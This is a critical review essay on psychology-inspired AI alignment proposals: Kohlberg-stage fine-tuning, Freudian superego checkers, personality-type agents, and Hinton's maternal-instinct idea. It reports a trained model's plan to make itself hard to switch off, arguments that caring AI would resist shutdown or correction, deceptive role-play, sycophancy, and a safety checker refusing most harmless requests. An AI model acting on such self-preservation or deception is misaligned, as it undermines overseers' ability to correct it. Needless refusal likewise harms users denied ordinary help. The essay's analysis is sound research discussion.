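Endo compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so we don't know whether Kohlberg's stages contributed to GPT-4o's improvement. Fifty careful answers about honesty and respect for other people, written without using the stages, might have worked just as well, and plain refusals of requests to deceive might have worked better.

The improvement might not depend on the ethical content. The test measures whether a model follows an instruction to play a deceptive character. If fine-tuning on 50 ordinary questions and answers made GPT-4o less responsive to such instructions, it would deceive less often for that reason alone. It might then also ignore harmless instructions. Endo's check of 15 general questions, such as how to remove a blood stain, wasn't designed to detect this.

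It is also hard to decide what counts as deceptive. The 2025 report quotes the trained GPT-4o's reply to a request to eliminate human interference. The reply sets out a plan to secure the model's continued existence by emphasising universal values, sharing knowledge and building cooperative relationships, so that people see its existence as "natural and indispensable". Endo presents this as a success, although the plan is still meant to make the model hard to switch off. The trained Qwen3-32B's plan for gaining power and influence also appeals to universal principles and collaboration with humans, but in 2026 Endo quotes it as an example of misused ethics. The complete answers may differ more than these passages do, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about both. Endo didn't measure how often the two reviewers agreed about deception.

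Endo mainly attributes the difference between the models to the depth of their training. He fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which he infers adjusted the whole network. For the Llama and Qwen3 models, he used a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. His explanation is plausible, but GPT-4o also wrote the Stage 6 answers used in the training, so it was learning from its own writing while the other models were learning from another model's. Endo mentions both problems and suggests training all the models by the same method.

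A fairer experiment would use the same model, the same 50 dilemmas and the same training method, and change only the answers. One group of answers would express Stage 6 principles, and a second would give Stage 4 reasons, such as the duty to be honest with an employer. A third would focus on who would be hurt, following Gilligan, and a fourth would be equally well written but have no moral content. Reviewers would grade the results without knowing which version produced them. If the Stage 6 version deceived least, developers would have a reason to train models on Stage 6 answers.

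### Whether Stage 6 is the right target

Endo gives three reasons for choosing Stage 6: its principles apply to unfamiliar situations, many cultures share them, and a model that holds them should be harder to corrupt. Snarey's findings make the second reason doubtful. Most traditions value justice and dignity in some form, but they disagree about what these require and how much weight to give loyalty, authority or care. Endo accepts that Gilligan's criticism is partly valid and suggests trying other ethical frameworks in future.

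Even if psychologists found that everyone passes through Kohlberg's stages in order, it wouldn't follow that the later stages are morally better, since people also acquire prejudices as they grow up. Kohlberg needed a philosophical argument for his ranking, and he relied on a tradition that runs from Immanuel Kant to John Rawls. Someone who judges actions by their consequences, or who thinks morality begins with obligations to family, has no reason to accept that ranking. A developer who trains a model toward Stage 6 is taking a side in this dispute, even if calling the change "growth" makes it sound like maturity.

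Stage 6 is also a risky training target, because a Stage 6 reasoner follows universal principles even when they conflict with the law, and the stage doesn't specify which principles. Unless its principles required it to accept human control, an AI devoted to justice would have the coffee robot's reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't pursue its goal once switched off.

Suppose Heinz asks for help from an AI agent that manages a pharmacy's orders. The agent could falsify a record to send him the drug and defend this with an excellent Stage 6 argument about the equal worth of every life. Most developers would probably prefer an agent that took roughly the approach Amy suggested, by telling a doctor how urgent the case was, looking for a charity or a cheaper supplier, and asking the inventor to accept payment later.

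## Freud's superego and personality types in language model agents

A second program could check the pharmacy agent's plans before the agent carried them out. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025) describe such a checker in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*. They call it a superego, after Sigmund Freud's name for the part of the mind that judges the rest. Other designers have used Freud's ideas, or the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, to give an agent an inner life or a character.

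### Freud's three parts and Minsky's censors

In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), Freud divided the mind into three parts. The id consists of drives that press for immediate satisfaction. The ego deals with the outside world and tries to control the id, as a rider tries to control a stronger horse. The superego forms in early childhood, when children adopt their parents' standards, and makes them feel guilty when they fall short. As Magee explains in *Geist in the Machine* (2026), the superego contains commands as well as prohibitions. A boy feels he ought to be like his father, but also that some things are for his father alone.

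Scholars still dispute whether Freud's theory is science. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that it could explain any behavior. For example, a Freudian can attribute one man's pushing a child into the water to drown it to repression, and another man's dying to save the child to sublimation, the redirection of a drive toward something admirable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that some of Freud's claims were testable, but that the evidence from Freud's patients didn't support them. Psychologists accept that a lot of mental activity happens outside awareness, but this doesn't require an id, an ego and a superego.

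Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, found Freud more useful than most engineers have. In a 1980 paper on humour, he started from Freud's idea that a joke slips a forbidden thought past a mental censor, and proposed that people also need censors against bad reasoning. *The Society of Mind* (1986) distinguishes these censors from suppressors. A suppressor stops a person from acting on a bad idea after it occurs, while a censor learns which states of mind usually lead to the idea and interrupts them so that it never occurs. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky described six levels of mental activity and compared them with Freud's scheme, with instincts at the bottom, ideals and taboos at the top, and the thinking that has to reconcile them in between.

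Engineers can use Minsky's distinction even if Freud was wrong about people. They can block an agent's bad plans or try to make the agent less likely to form them, and they can measure how well each approach works.

### Watson's superego agent

Watson and colleagues' system starts with an ordinary agent that makes plans and uses tools. The user gives it one or more "constitutions", written sets of rules for, say, a vegan, an observant Jew or a primary school. The user also sets how strictly each applies, from 1 for a gentle suggestion to 5 for an absolute requirement. The system also has a "universal ethical floor", basic rules against serious harm that users can't switch off.

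The superego is a separate component that uses a language model to compare each of the agent's plans with the rules before the agent acts. It can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. Suppose someone with a severe nut allergy asks for a birthday cake, and the agent picks one from a factory that handles nuts. The superego could stop the order and propose a different cake.

Watson and colleagues first tested the system on prompts that people had written to trick models into giving harmful answers. The share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 9.1% to 2.1%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.7% to one answer out of 4,000, which the researchers think the grading program misjudged.

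They then used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, such as fraud and harassment, with a matching set of harmless ones:

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 52.6% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with superego | 99.4% | about 75% at first, about 50% after revision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.0% | about 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with early superego | 100% | about 52% at first |
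| Claude Sonnet 4 with revised superego | 96.6% | 2.27% |

The superego clearly stopped a lot of harm, but the 100% figure in the paper's summary comes from an early version that also refused a large share of the harmless requests. The version that refused only 2.27% of harmless requests let some harmful ones through. With Gemini, about half the harmless requests still failed after revision. An assistant that failed ordinary requests that often would be close to useless, though ordinary requests might fare better because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are designed to resemble its harmful ones. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 of the refusals with Claude and judged 11 appropriate, including the refusal of a request that looked like gift card fraud.

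The improvement with Claude came from rewriting the superego's instructions in plain English, which is much easier than retraining a model. One new instruction told it to assume that people who can get into an account have permission to use it. That is usually reasonable, but it would also help someone using a stolen password. Watson and colleagues say they wrote no rules for particular test questions. However, they revised the instructions after studying refusals on this benchmark and then measured the result on the same benchmark, so we don't know how well the revision would work on new requests.

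These benchmarks also didn't test the personal constitutions, the main novelty, because the superego enforced only the universal floor. In an informal test, the researchers loaded 28 constitutions and had the agent plan a picnic. It used a few of them and justified its choices by citing two that didn't exist. The researchers also compared the superego only with having no checker. Putting the same rules in the agent's own instructions would take less computation and might have worked nearly as well.

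### What Freud adds

Watson and colleagues use "superego" mainly as a label for a plan checker, and they say they draw on Freud loosely. In Freud's theory, the superego grows out of childhood attachments, works partly outside awareness and punishes wishes as well as actions. Users of Watson and colleagues' system choose a superego from a menu and can turn its setting down from 5 to 2. It is what Minsky calls a suppressor, because the agent keeps forming bad plans. Watson and colleagues accept that it doesn't change the agent's goals and that a sufficiently capable agent might get around it.

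Freud's theory gives an engineer no way to decide how strict to make a filter. A Freudian could say that a model that refuses half of all harmless requests has too harsh a superego, but any strict filter refuses too much.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses Freud for diagnosis instead. It compares training on human feedback to a partial and fragile superego, a thin layer over a model that still contains something like an id. Whether this training changes a model only on the surface is an important question, but researchers can answer it only by examining models, and the comparison with Freud provides no evidence.

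Magee has gone further in testing a Freudian component. In *The Drama Machine* (2024), Magee and colleagues paired an ego with a superego to make simulated characters less flat, but they didn't measure the improvement. Magee's newer project is an AI tutor with a superego that reviews what the tutor is about to tell the student. The experiment also varied whether the tutor's instructions, inspired by the philosopher Hegel, told it to treat the student as an independent thinker. Magee credits these instructions with large improvements, of 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations. The main result therefore came from the Hegelian instructions rather than the superego, and perhaps simply telling the tutor to respect its students would have worked as well. Language models played the tutor, the student and the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether real students would learn more.

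In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) keep Freud's terms only as "secondary analogies". Their agent has no superego module. It stores facts and emotional memories separately, looks for emotional memories relevant to the situation, and picks the ones with the greatest emotional weight. In one scenario, a woman called Sara is in a family dispute over an unpaid electricity bill. The researchers had marked ten of her memories as critical to the conflict, and did the same for the main character in two other scenarios.

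The full system retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten critical memories, compared with 5.0 without the ranking by emotional weight. That result may be partly built in, because if the critical memories also carried the greatest weight, a system that selects by weight would find them. Five people who rated the agent's answers slightly preferred the full system, but the difference could have been due to chance. Still, the ablation tested one specific component, while Watson's benchmarks did not separately test the idea of a superego. Amanlou and colleagues could run the ablation only because they had translated Freud into ordinary claims about memory, which kept little of his theory.

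### Sixteen characters with an unconscious

In *Humanoid Artificial Consciousness Designed with Large Language Model Based on Psychoanalysis*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) combine Freud with the Myers-Briggs types and Maslow's needs. They had ChatGPT write 16 characters, one for each type, with an age, a life story and memories. Each character also ranks Maslow's five needs, sometimes in a different order from his.

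When something happens to a character, a language model writes a conversation between three parts of the character's mind. Self-awareness makes the decisions, the preconscious handles social norms, and the unconscious contributes emotions and instincts. This division follows Freud's earlier model, which divided the mind by degrees of awareness, with some additions from Carl Jung. It doesn't match the id, ego and superego.

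One character, Eleanor, is a warm 62-year-old who ranks love and belonging first and physiological needs last. A friend misses the last train home and has to stay the night. In her self-awareness, Eleanor sees a chance to be hospitable, and in her unconscious, she worries about how the friend will manage without their things. She decides to provide what the friend needs and plan a cozy breakfast.

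Kim and colleagues tested all 16 characters in ten situations. They kept survey answers from 162 people, who each read the profiles of four characters and rated how likely the characters' reactions were, from 1 to 5. Most characters averaged around 4. The exception was Alex, a ten-year-old boy whose situations included driving to work. The paper's text gives his average as 3.81, but its statistical table implies about 2.8.

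ChatGPT also graded the conversations, mostly favourably, although it had helped write the characters. Two human experts found the reasoning generally appropriate but the characters "strikingly similar". They had expected the unconscious to produce something like gut reactions, but it produced whole paragraphs of explanation.

This evaluation supports the modest claim that a language model can write believable reactions for a character it has a description of. Kim and colleagues conclude that they have shown human consciousness can be modelled, but that doesn't follow, since characters in novels also react believably. The study also had no version without the three-part mind, the types or the needs, so we can't tell whether any of them helped. And because there was only one character per type, Alex's low score reflects his age more than his type.

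Researchers could easily test whether the personality types matter by showing raters Eleanor's reactions with another character's profile. If the ratings barely fell, her type had made little difference, and the experts' comments suggest that this might happen. Researchers could also delete the unconscious's lines and see whether Eleanor still planned breakfast. Kim and colleagues treat the visible conversation as showing why a character acts, but they didn't test whether the conversation affects the action.

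Psychological agents can have better tests than this. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the parts of their agent one at a time. Longer-lasting moods raised its score for natural emotions from 3.65 to 4.36 out of 5, and a mind-wandering module raised the variety of its behaviour from 2.73 to 3.93. They used only three raters and three scenes, but their results at least connect each improvement to a particular part.

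### The evidence on the Myers-Briggs types

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed their questionnaire from Jung's theory of psychological types. It gives each person one letter from each of four pairs:

- Extraversion or introversion: whether company or solitude gives them energy.
- Sensing or intuition: whether they attend to concrete facts or to patterns.
- Thinking or feeling: whether they decide by logic or by values and the effect on people.
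- Judging or perceiving: whether they like to settle plans or keep their options open.

The four choices produce sixteen types, such as Eleanor's ENFJ.

The main objection is that most people score near the middle of these scales rather than falling into two groups. On a scale from 0 to 100 with the dividing line at 50, people who score 49 and 51 get opposite letters, while people who score 51 and 99 get the same one. In 1989, the psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa found no good evidence for distinct types. They did find that the four scales correspond fairly well to four of the Big Five traits, so the questionnaire does measure something.

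Forced categories also make the types unstable. In a 1993 review, David Pittenger reported that as many as half of people got a different type when they retook the test, even after only five weeks. This can happen even if each scale is reasonably reliable. If a person has an 85% chance of getting the same letter again on each of the four scales, independently of the others, the chance of getting the same type again is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

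This kind of instability matters less for a language model, because the designer can repeat the instruction to be an ENFJ every time. In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) also propose treating the four scales as continuous, although they still give each agent one of the sixteen types. A designer needs to know whether assigning a type changes what the agent does.

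### Changing what a model says and what it does

A personality instruction easily changes a model's style. In Besta and colleagues' study, agents assigned Feeling types wrote more emotional stories with happier endings. The agents also answered an online personality test in line with their types. But their instructions included four sample answers matching those types, so the test partly measured whether they could follow examples.

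The types also affected some decisions. GPT-4o agents played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Thinking types betrayed the other player in about 90% of rounds and Feeling types in about 50%. But telling an agent to be logical or empathetic is practically advice on how to play this game, and a direct request to cooperate might have worked better. The types made very little difference on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

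Besta and colleagues suggest using introverted agents where trust and safety matter, because these agents were more honest. In each round of a game, agents announced a move before making one. Introverted agents made the move they had announced about 54% of the time, compared with 33% for extraverted agents. Even the introverted agents therefore broke their word in about 46% of rounds, which is too often for safety-critical work.

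Telling a model to adopt a personality trait often doesn't change behaviour that is less obviously connected to the instruction. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, and the models then described themselves as much more agreeable. The researchers also measured sycophancy by asking about moral dilemmas and checking whether a model changed its answer after a user disagreed. The instruction had almost no effect on sycophancy, although one would expect an agreeable person to give way more often.

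Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found something similar with 11 models and 30 invented characters. Playing a character made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but no better at predicting behaviour. Broad traits predicted almost nothing. Questions about the specific behaviour did better within a single conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 across three of the four tasks. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty remained at 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell to about zero.

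These two studies used the Big Five and other questionnaires instead of the Myers-Briggs types, and they changed the models only through instructions. Training can have deeper effects. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of four small models, one to prefer Thinking answers and the other to prefer Feeling answers, using the paired-answer method that Endo used for moral stages. The models' scores on reading, science and arithmetic hardly changed, but many of their choices did. When recommending films, the Feeling version of one Llama model asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, compared with 5.9% for the Thinking version.

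The researchers then told the trained models to act as the opposite type. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the effect of training stayed in the same direction. That figure overstates how well the effect survived, because it includes cases where very little of it remained. In one task, the same Llama model chose between a machine it had seen pay out once and another it had seen three times. It picked the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time before training and 31.3% after Feeling training. An instruction to act as a Thinking type raised this to 66.3%, undoing about four-fifths of the change, but the case still counts toward the 73.9%.

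"Feeling" may be the wrong name for what the models learned. Nothing in the Myers-Briggs theory obviously predicts that people who value empathy will avoid unfamiliar machines. The Thinking answers may have sounded more decisive, and the models may have learned decisiveness instead. Training on pairs of answers that differed only in decisiveness would help settle this. Until then, a company that trains an assistant to sound warmer should check whether it has also changed how the assistant handles risk.

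## Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton thinks people will survive alongside superintelligent AI only if it really cares about them. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped lead to today's AI, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI models. His reason, as CNN's Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, was that a mother and her baby are the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

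Hinton disagrees with technology companies that hope to keep AI submissive. He thinks a much smarter system will find ways around any restraint, and may control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He also expects any capable agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. So he wants AI to care about people enough that it won't use its advantages against them. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

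Hinton has repeated the proposal many times since. Asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really" and added, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." Balogh (2026) quotes this exchange in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and tries to begin the work. In December 2025, Hinton discussed the idea on the television programme *GZERO World*. GZERO Media (2025) suggested that the idea could lead to cooperation between the United States and China, since no government wants AI to take over. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) that cognitive scientists disputed the idea after Hinton spoke at a summit in New York.

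By October 2026 Hinton himself was questioning, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last even if the system could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In an interview with The Telegraph, described in Landymore's *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (2026), he said "we're toast" unless AI really cares about us. He also said that AI already has as much subjective experience as people do and that it is hypocritical to give it fewer rights. If he is right, it is fair to ask whether we should build conscious beings that put our interests ahead of their own.

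### Does a baby control its mother?

Babies are one of several examples of a less capable party getting its way. A patient may know nothing about surgery and still refuse an operation, though Hinton could reply that laws and professional rules restrain the surgeon, and that a superintelligence could ignore both. But a dog can get its owner out of bed on a wet morning, and a man with dementia can depend on his daughter for years, often without anyone forcing her to help. These last two examples support Hinton's broader point that care can protect the weaker party, but they also suggest that the care needn't be maternal.

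A baby influences its mother, but "control" is too strong a word for it. Its crying alerts her that something is wrong, and she decides what to do about it. If the baby needs a vaccination, she will go ahead however loudly it objects. The baby's welfare is one of her goals, but people who want to control AI usually want to be able to correct it or switch it off when it disagrees with them, which a baby can't do to its mother.

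A mother's interests also differ from her baby's. In 1974, the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that natural selection should favour children who demand more from their mothers than it suits the mothers to give, because a mother may do better by saving some effort for other children. Weaning is a familiar example. AI shares no genes with us, so its designers would have to supply the whole motive to care, but they could leave out the motive to hold back care for the sake of other offspring.

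Caring also wouldn't remove the two subgoals that worry Hinton. A mother who wants to protect her baby has to stay alive, and she needs some control over the baby's surroundings. A caring AI that expected people to be worse off without it would have the same kind of reason as the coffee robot to resist being switched off. It might still be much safer than an indifferent AI, but only if its judgment about what is good for people is sound.

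### Looking after adults

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes Hinton as saying of superintelligent AI, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Parents are supposed to give children more freedom as they grow up, but humans might never outgrow the role of babies, because the machines would presumably keep getting more capable.

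Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-founder of World Labs, objected at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. Egan reports that she called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to develop collaborative relationships between people and AI. Both aims are attractive, but Hinton could ask what would make a far more capable AI keep respecting our dignity or cooperating with us.

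Suppose a 70-year-old woman with a weak heart wants to hike alone in the mountains. An AI that only followed instructions would book her bus ticket. An AI that put her safety above everything else would try to keep her at home, perhaps by exaggerating the chance of a storm. A good friend would explain the risk, find out why the hike matters to her, and help her plan a safer route if she still wanted to go.

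Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on Alison Gopnik's view that good caregivers help people become agents in their own right instead of steering them to a fixed result. Rousse also accepts the writer Brian Christian's point that caregivers often go against what someone wants at the moment for that person's good, but adds that ethical care has to respect autonomy and avoid domination. These principles conflict in the hiker's case, and a machine would need a way to choose between them. A commentary on the website illuminem suggests penalising harm to people and rewarding actions that support their safety. Used alone, such a reward would favour keeping the hiker at home.

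An AI could also do harm by helping too much. Stuart Russell uses the term "human enfeeblement" for the danger that people will forget how to run their own civilisation once machines do it for them. Rousse worries that people will also lose the ability to care about things. For example, someone who lets an AI write every difficult letter may get worse at putting a vague worry into words for another person. Rousse also thinks people need practice at noticing what matters, committing themselves without guarantees, and making and keeping promises to one another. This argument is philosophical and includes no experiments, but it suggests useful tests. Researchers could compare how well people settle a disagreement without help after a year with or without an assistant.

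### Would the machine keep its instinct?

According to Egan, Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that most superintelligent mothers would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. This is one of the better steps in his argument. Like the coffee robot, a system that cares about people would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it would probably refuse to stop caring.

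A system with a slightly mistaken idea of care would have the same reason to protect the mistake. If it put people's safety above their freedom, it would expect a correction to lead to people being harmed, and so it might resist being corrected.

A system could also lose the motive by accident. Suppose each rewrite of its code has a 1% chance of damaging its concern for people without the system noticing. The chance that its concern survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A careful system would check its work and might repair the damage, but a check designed by the damaged version could miss it. Hinton's later doubt is justified, because a system that wants to keep caring about people could still fail to do so. His word "most" is also worrying, since a single powerful system that gave up its instinct could cause a disaster.

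### What research says about parental care

The popular idea of a maternal instinct is that giving birth makes every woman automatically love her baby and know how to care for it. Harrison Dupré objects in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women don't feel an immediate connection with their baby and that the bond often takes time to learn. The article quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea over decades to sell an image of what a mother should be.

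Parental care is partly innate, but it is more complicated than the popular idea of maternal instinct. The hormones of pregnancy and birth prepare many mammals to respond to their young. Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid pups, but a rat that has just given birth will gather them into a nest and lick them. In 1967, the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that females without these hormonal changes began to do the same after about a week of living with pups, and so did males. The hormonal changes therefore bring on care much sooner, but contact with pups can be enough.

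Some of the brain circuits for parental behaviour are also present in both sexes. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that parental behaviour depends on. When the researchers destroyed many of these neurons, both mothers and fathers looked after pups less well. Males that have never mated often attack pups, but they groomed them when the researchers activated these neurons. Mice also learn parental behaviour from one another. In a 2021 study from Robert Froemke's laboratory, inexperienced females began to retrieve pups after watching mothers do it.

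Human fathers change too. In the Philippines, Lee Gettler and colleagues measured the testosterone of several hundred men before and after some of them became fathers, and reported in 2011 that it fell sharply in the new fathers. It was lowest in those who spent the most time on childcare. In 2014, Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned the brains of 89 new parents while they watched videos of themselves with their babies. Fathers raising a child without a mother had amygdala activity similar to that of mothers who were the main caregivers. The more time fathers spent looking after the baby, the stronger the connection was between the amygdala and a region involved in understanding other people. The study can't prove that childcare caused the difference, since men whose brains already differed in this way may do more of it, but it fits the animal research.

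Adoptive parents can provide excellent care without going through pregnancy. A 2009 review by Linda van den Dries and colleagues found that children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached to their parents as other children. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that human mothers evolved to raise children with a lot of help from relatives and others, and that a mother who expects no support is more likely to neglect or abandon a baby.

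Parents seem to learn to care largely through experience and other people, helped by innate drives that make this learning easier. This resembles Byrnes's account of social drives, which he considers an unsolved engineering problem. If fathers and adoptive parents can come to love a child, a machine might not need to copy pregnancy, which is encouraging for Hinton. But there is no single instinct for a designer to find and install.

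Parents' reliance on social support is less encouraging. In Las Vegas, Hinton mentioned social pressure as well as instinct, but a superintelligence might have no relatives to help it and no neighbours whose opinion it had to consider. Our species has also survived even though some parents neglect or abuse their children, partly because other adults can step in. If a single system looked after everyone, there might be nobody to step in.

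### Objections from biology and gender

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that AI lacks. TechCentral.ie agrees and suggests that people use the mother metaphor because engineers have no satisfying answer to the control problem. Hinton has said that he doesn't know how to carry out his proposal, so for now the metaphor mainly describes a result he wants.

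But Thagard's objection doesn't rule out an AI that reliably gives great weight to people's interests, and such an AI would be safe enough even if it felt nothing and had no oxytocin. The objection is stronger against the claim that mothers prove such an AI is possible. If mothers care because of their bodies and hormones, their example is weak evidence that a machine without either can be made to care.

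Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard that biochemistry is a problem, but argues that a machine's strategic simulation of emotion is another. In practice, if developers reward an AI for answers that people find caring, they may get one that is good at seeming to care, just as models trained on Kohlberg's stages learned to write like mature moral reasoners. Developers would need to see what the AI does when caring would put it at a disadvantage and nobody will know.

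Harrison Dupré's complaint about gender is partly about the name. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes the proposal as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", although Hinton's quoted remarks don't mention femininity. Replacing "maternal instincts" with "parental care" would fix that part of the problem and fit the research better. The name could still affect the design, since an engineer who imagines an endlessly self-sacrificing mother might not think to include a parent's willingness to let a child climb a tree.

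### Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun himself had advocated for years. In *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, midian182 quotes him as recommending that designers hardwire AI so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails. LeCun's two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and he compares them all to the instincts and drives of animals.

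Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply suggests. Hinton started from the view that submission won't work. ABC Color's coverage of his Tenerife talk, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), contrasts a protective mother with an obedient assistant. LeCun wants AI to be both protective and obedient, and he has been less worried than Hinton about self-preservation. *the selfish machine* quotes him as writing that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". That is true, but an agent can have a reason to stay switched on without such an instinct.

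LeCun described the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An agent uses a model of the world to predict what would follow from each possible plan, and then chooses the plan with the lowest cost. The cost of a predicted situation s is

C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s)

The u's and v's are weights. Each IC is an intrinsic cost, which the designers set and training can't change. It might represent physical damage, low battery charge or a nearby person's distress. Each TC comes from a trainable part called the critic, which estimates future intrinsic costs. The agent stores past situations and the intrinsic costs that followed them, and the critic learns from these records to predict the costs from the situations.

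Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup, and each second of delay adds a 1-point penalty. The direct route takes 10 seconds but passes a toddler, with a 10% chance of a burn, for which the designers have set a penalty of 100 points. The expected penalty for this route is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. A detour takes 15 seconds and carries no risk of a burn, so its penalty is 15 and the robot takes it. A fixed penalty for burns might apply only when a burn happens, but the critic can learn that a toddler close to hot soup is a warning sign and raise a plan's penalty as soon as the plan brings them together.

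This is much more specific than a maternal instinct, and it doesn't require any theory about mothers. But a cost for human distress is hard to fix in place. A simple sensor can measure heat or battery charge, whereas measuring distress requires the robot to recognise what people feel. If designers write a fixed detector for smiles, the robot may learn to produce smiles without making anyone happier. If the detector learns, what it classifies as distress may change, so the cost is no longer entirely fixed. The paper's design also lets a component called the configurator adjust the weights to suit the task. A fixed cost for human distress would have no effect if the configurator set its weight to zero, so designers would have to protect the weights as well.

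Engineers have made more progress on the planning than on the guardrails. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. It chose actions by minimising the difference between the predicted scene and a picture of the goal. This is evidence that machines can plan with a learned world model, but the system had no fixed penalty for hurting someone and no drive toward empathy.

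### Training a machine to care

Some researchers have tried to train for compassion directly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a language model that received extra training on compassion between its general training and its final fine-tuning. The paper includes sample answers to a question about how to persuade people to give AI more autonomy. An ordinary version of the model gave a confused reply about humanity's destructive nature, while the compassionate version recommended making AI "truly helpful, harmless, and honest" and talked about harmonious coexistence. The second answer is clearly more pleasant, but it still treats greater AI autonomy as a goal, and we can't tell from kind language whether the model would give up power.

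*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that care comes from having a vulnerable body. It describes simulated agents that had to keep their internal states, such as energy, within safe limits. The agents cared for a partner when the partner's state affected their own, but not when they could merely observe it.

Suppose an agent tries to minimise its own hunger plus w times its partner's hunger. It has one piece of food, which would reduce its own hunger by 0.3 or its partner's by 0.6. With w at zero, it eats the food. Once w is above 0.5, it gives the food to its partner, because that reduces the total more. This help is unsurprising, since the designers put the partner's welfare into the agent's goal. It may still be useful, but an agent that minimises a reading of its partner's hunger could also lower that reading by breaking the sensor.

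The same paper discusses agents that try to keep as many future actions open as possible. One such agent gave up some of its own freedom to let a simulated pet move around more, although nobody had rewarded it for helping. But these agents also avoid death without any reward for survival, because death leaves them with no options. Such a machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off, so the method might produce some care but also the subgoal of self-preservation that Hinton fears.

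Balogh gives the most detailed response to Hinton, arguing that a network must be a child before it can be a mother. In Balogh's small simulated world, a few people sometimes ask for water and must get it within two steps. A "child" network can bring water, replace poisoned water, or do its own task for a reward. At first, a "mother" network blocks the child's harmful actions and teaches it to judge them. Later the mother is absent, and the reward for the child's own task can become much larger.

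The child scores each action by how much harm it can still guarantee to avoid. A score of 1 means no harm, 0.2 means that a request goes unanswered, and 0 means a poisoning. Suppose somebody has asked for water, the water is poisoned, and two steps remain:

| Action | Score for immediate harm | Score including later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
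| Do the ordinary version of its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

Doing the ordinary task causes no harm at first, but it leaves the child too little time to replace the water and then deliver it. If any actions score at least 0.5, a rule allows only those, so the child has to replace the water. When Balogh removed the child's ability to look ahead, it let people go thirsty when it could have helped them.

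The strict rule matters because rewards can grow. Suppose the designers instead multiplied the reward for each action by its score. Helping might earn 3 × 1 = 3. Ignoring the request would have a score of 0.2, so the child would ignore it once the reward for its own task exceeded 15. Under the strict rule, no reward is large enough to make the child ignore the request, as Balogh proves for the simulated world. Someone has to supply the concern for others, because Balogh also proves that a learner will develop in exactly the same way whatever happens to other people if neither its goal nor its information depends on them.

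In tests after further learning, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. They also completed all 270 episodes of a speech task without using a harmful word. These results are good, but they come from a world where the designers had defined every harm and could describe every relevant situation with 27 roles. The guarantees also require the child to have a correct model of the consequences of its actions. Balogh didn't test whether the child became more capable than its mother, which is the case that concerns Hinton.

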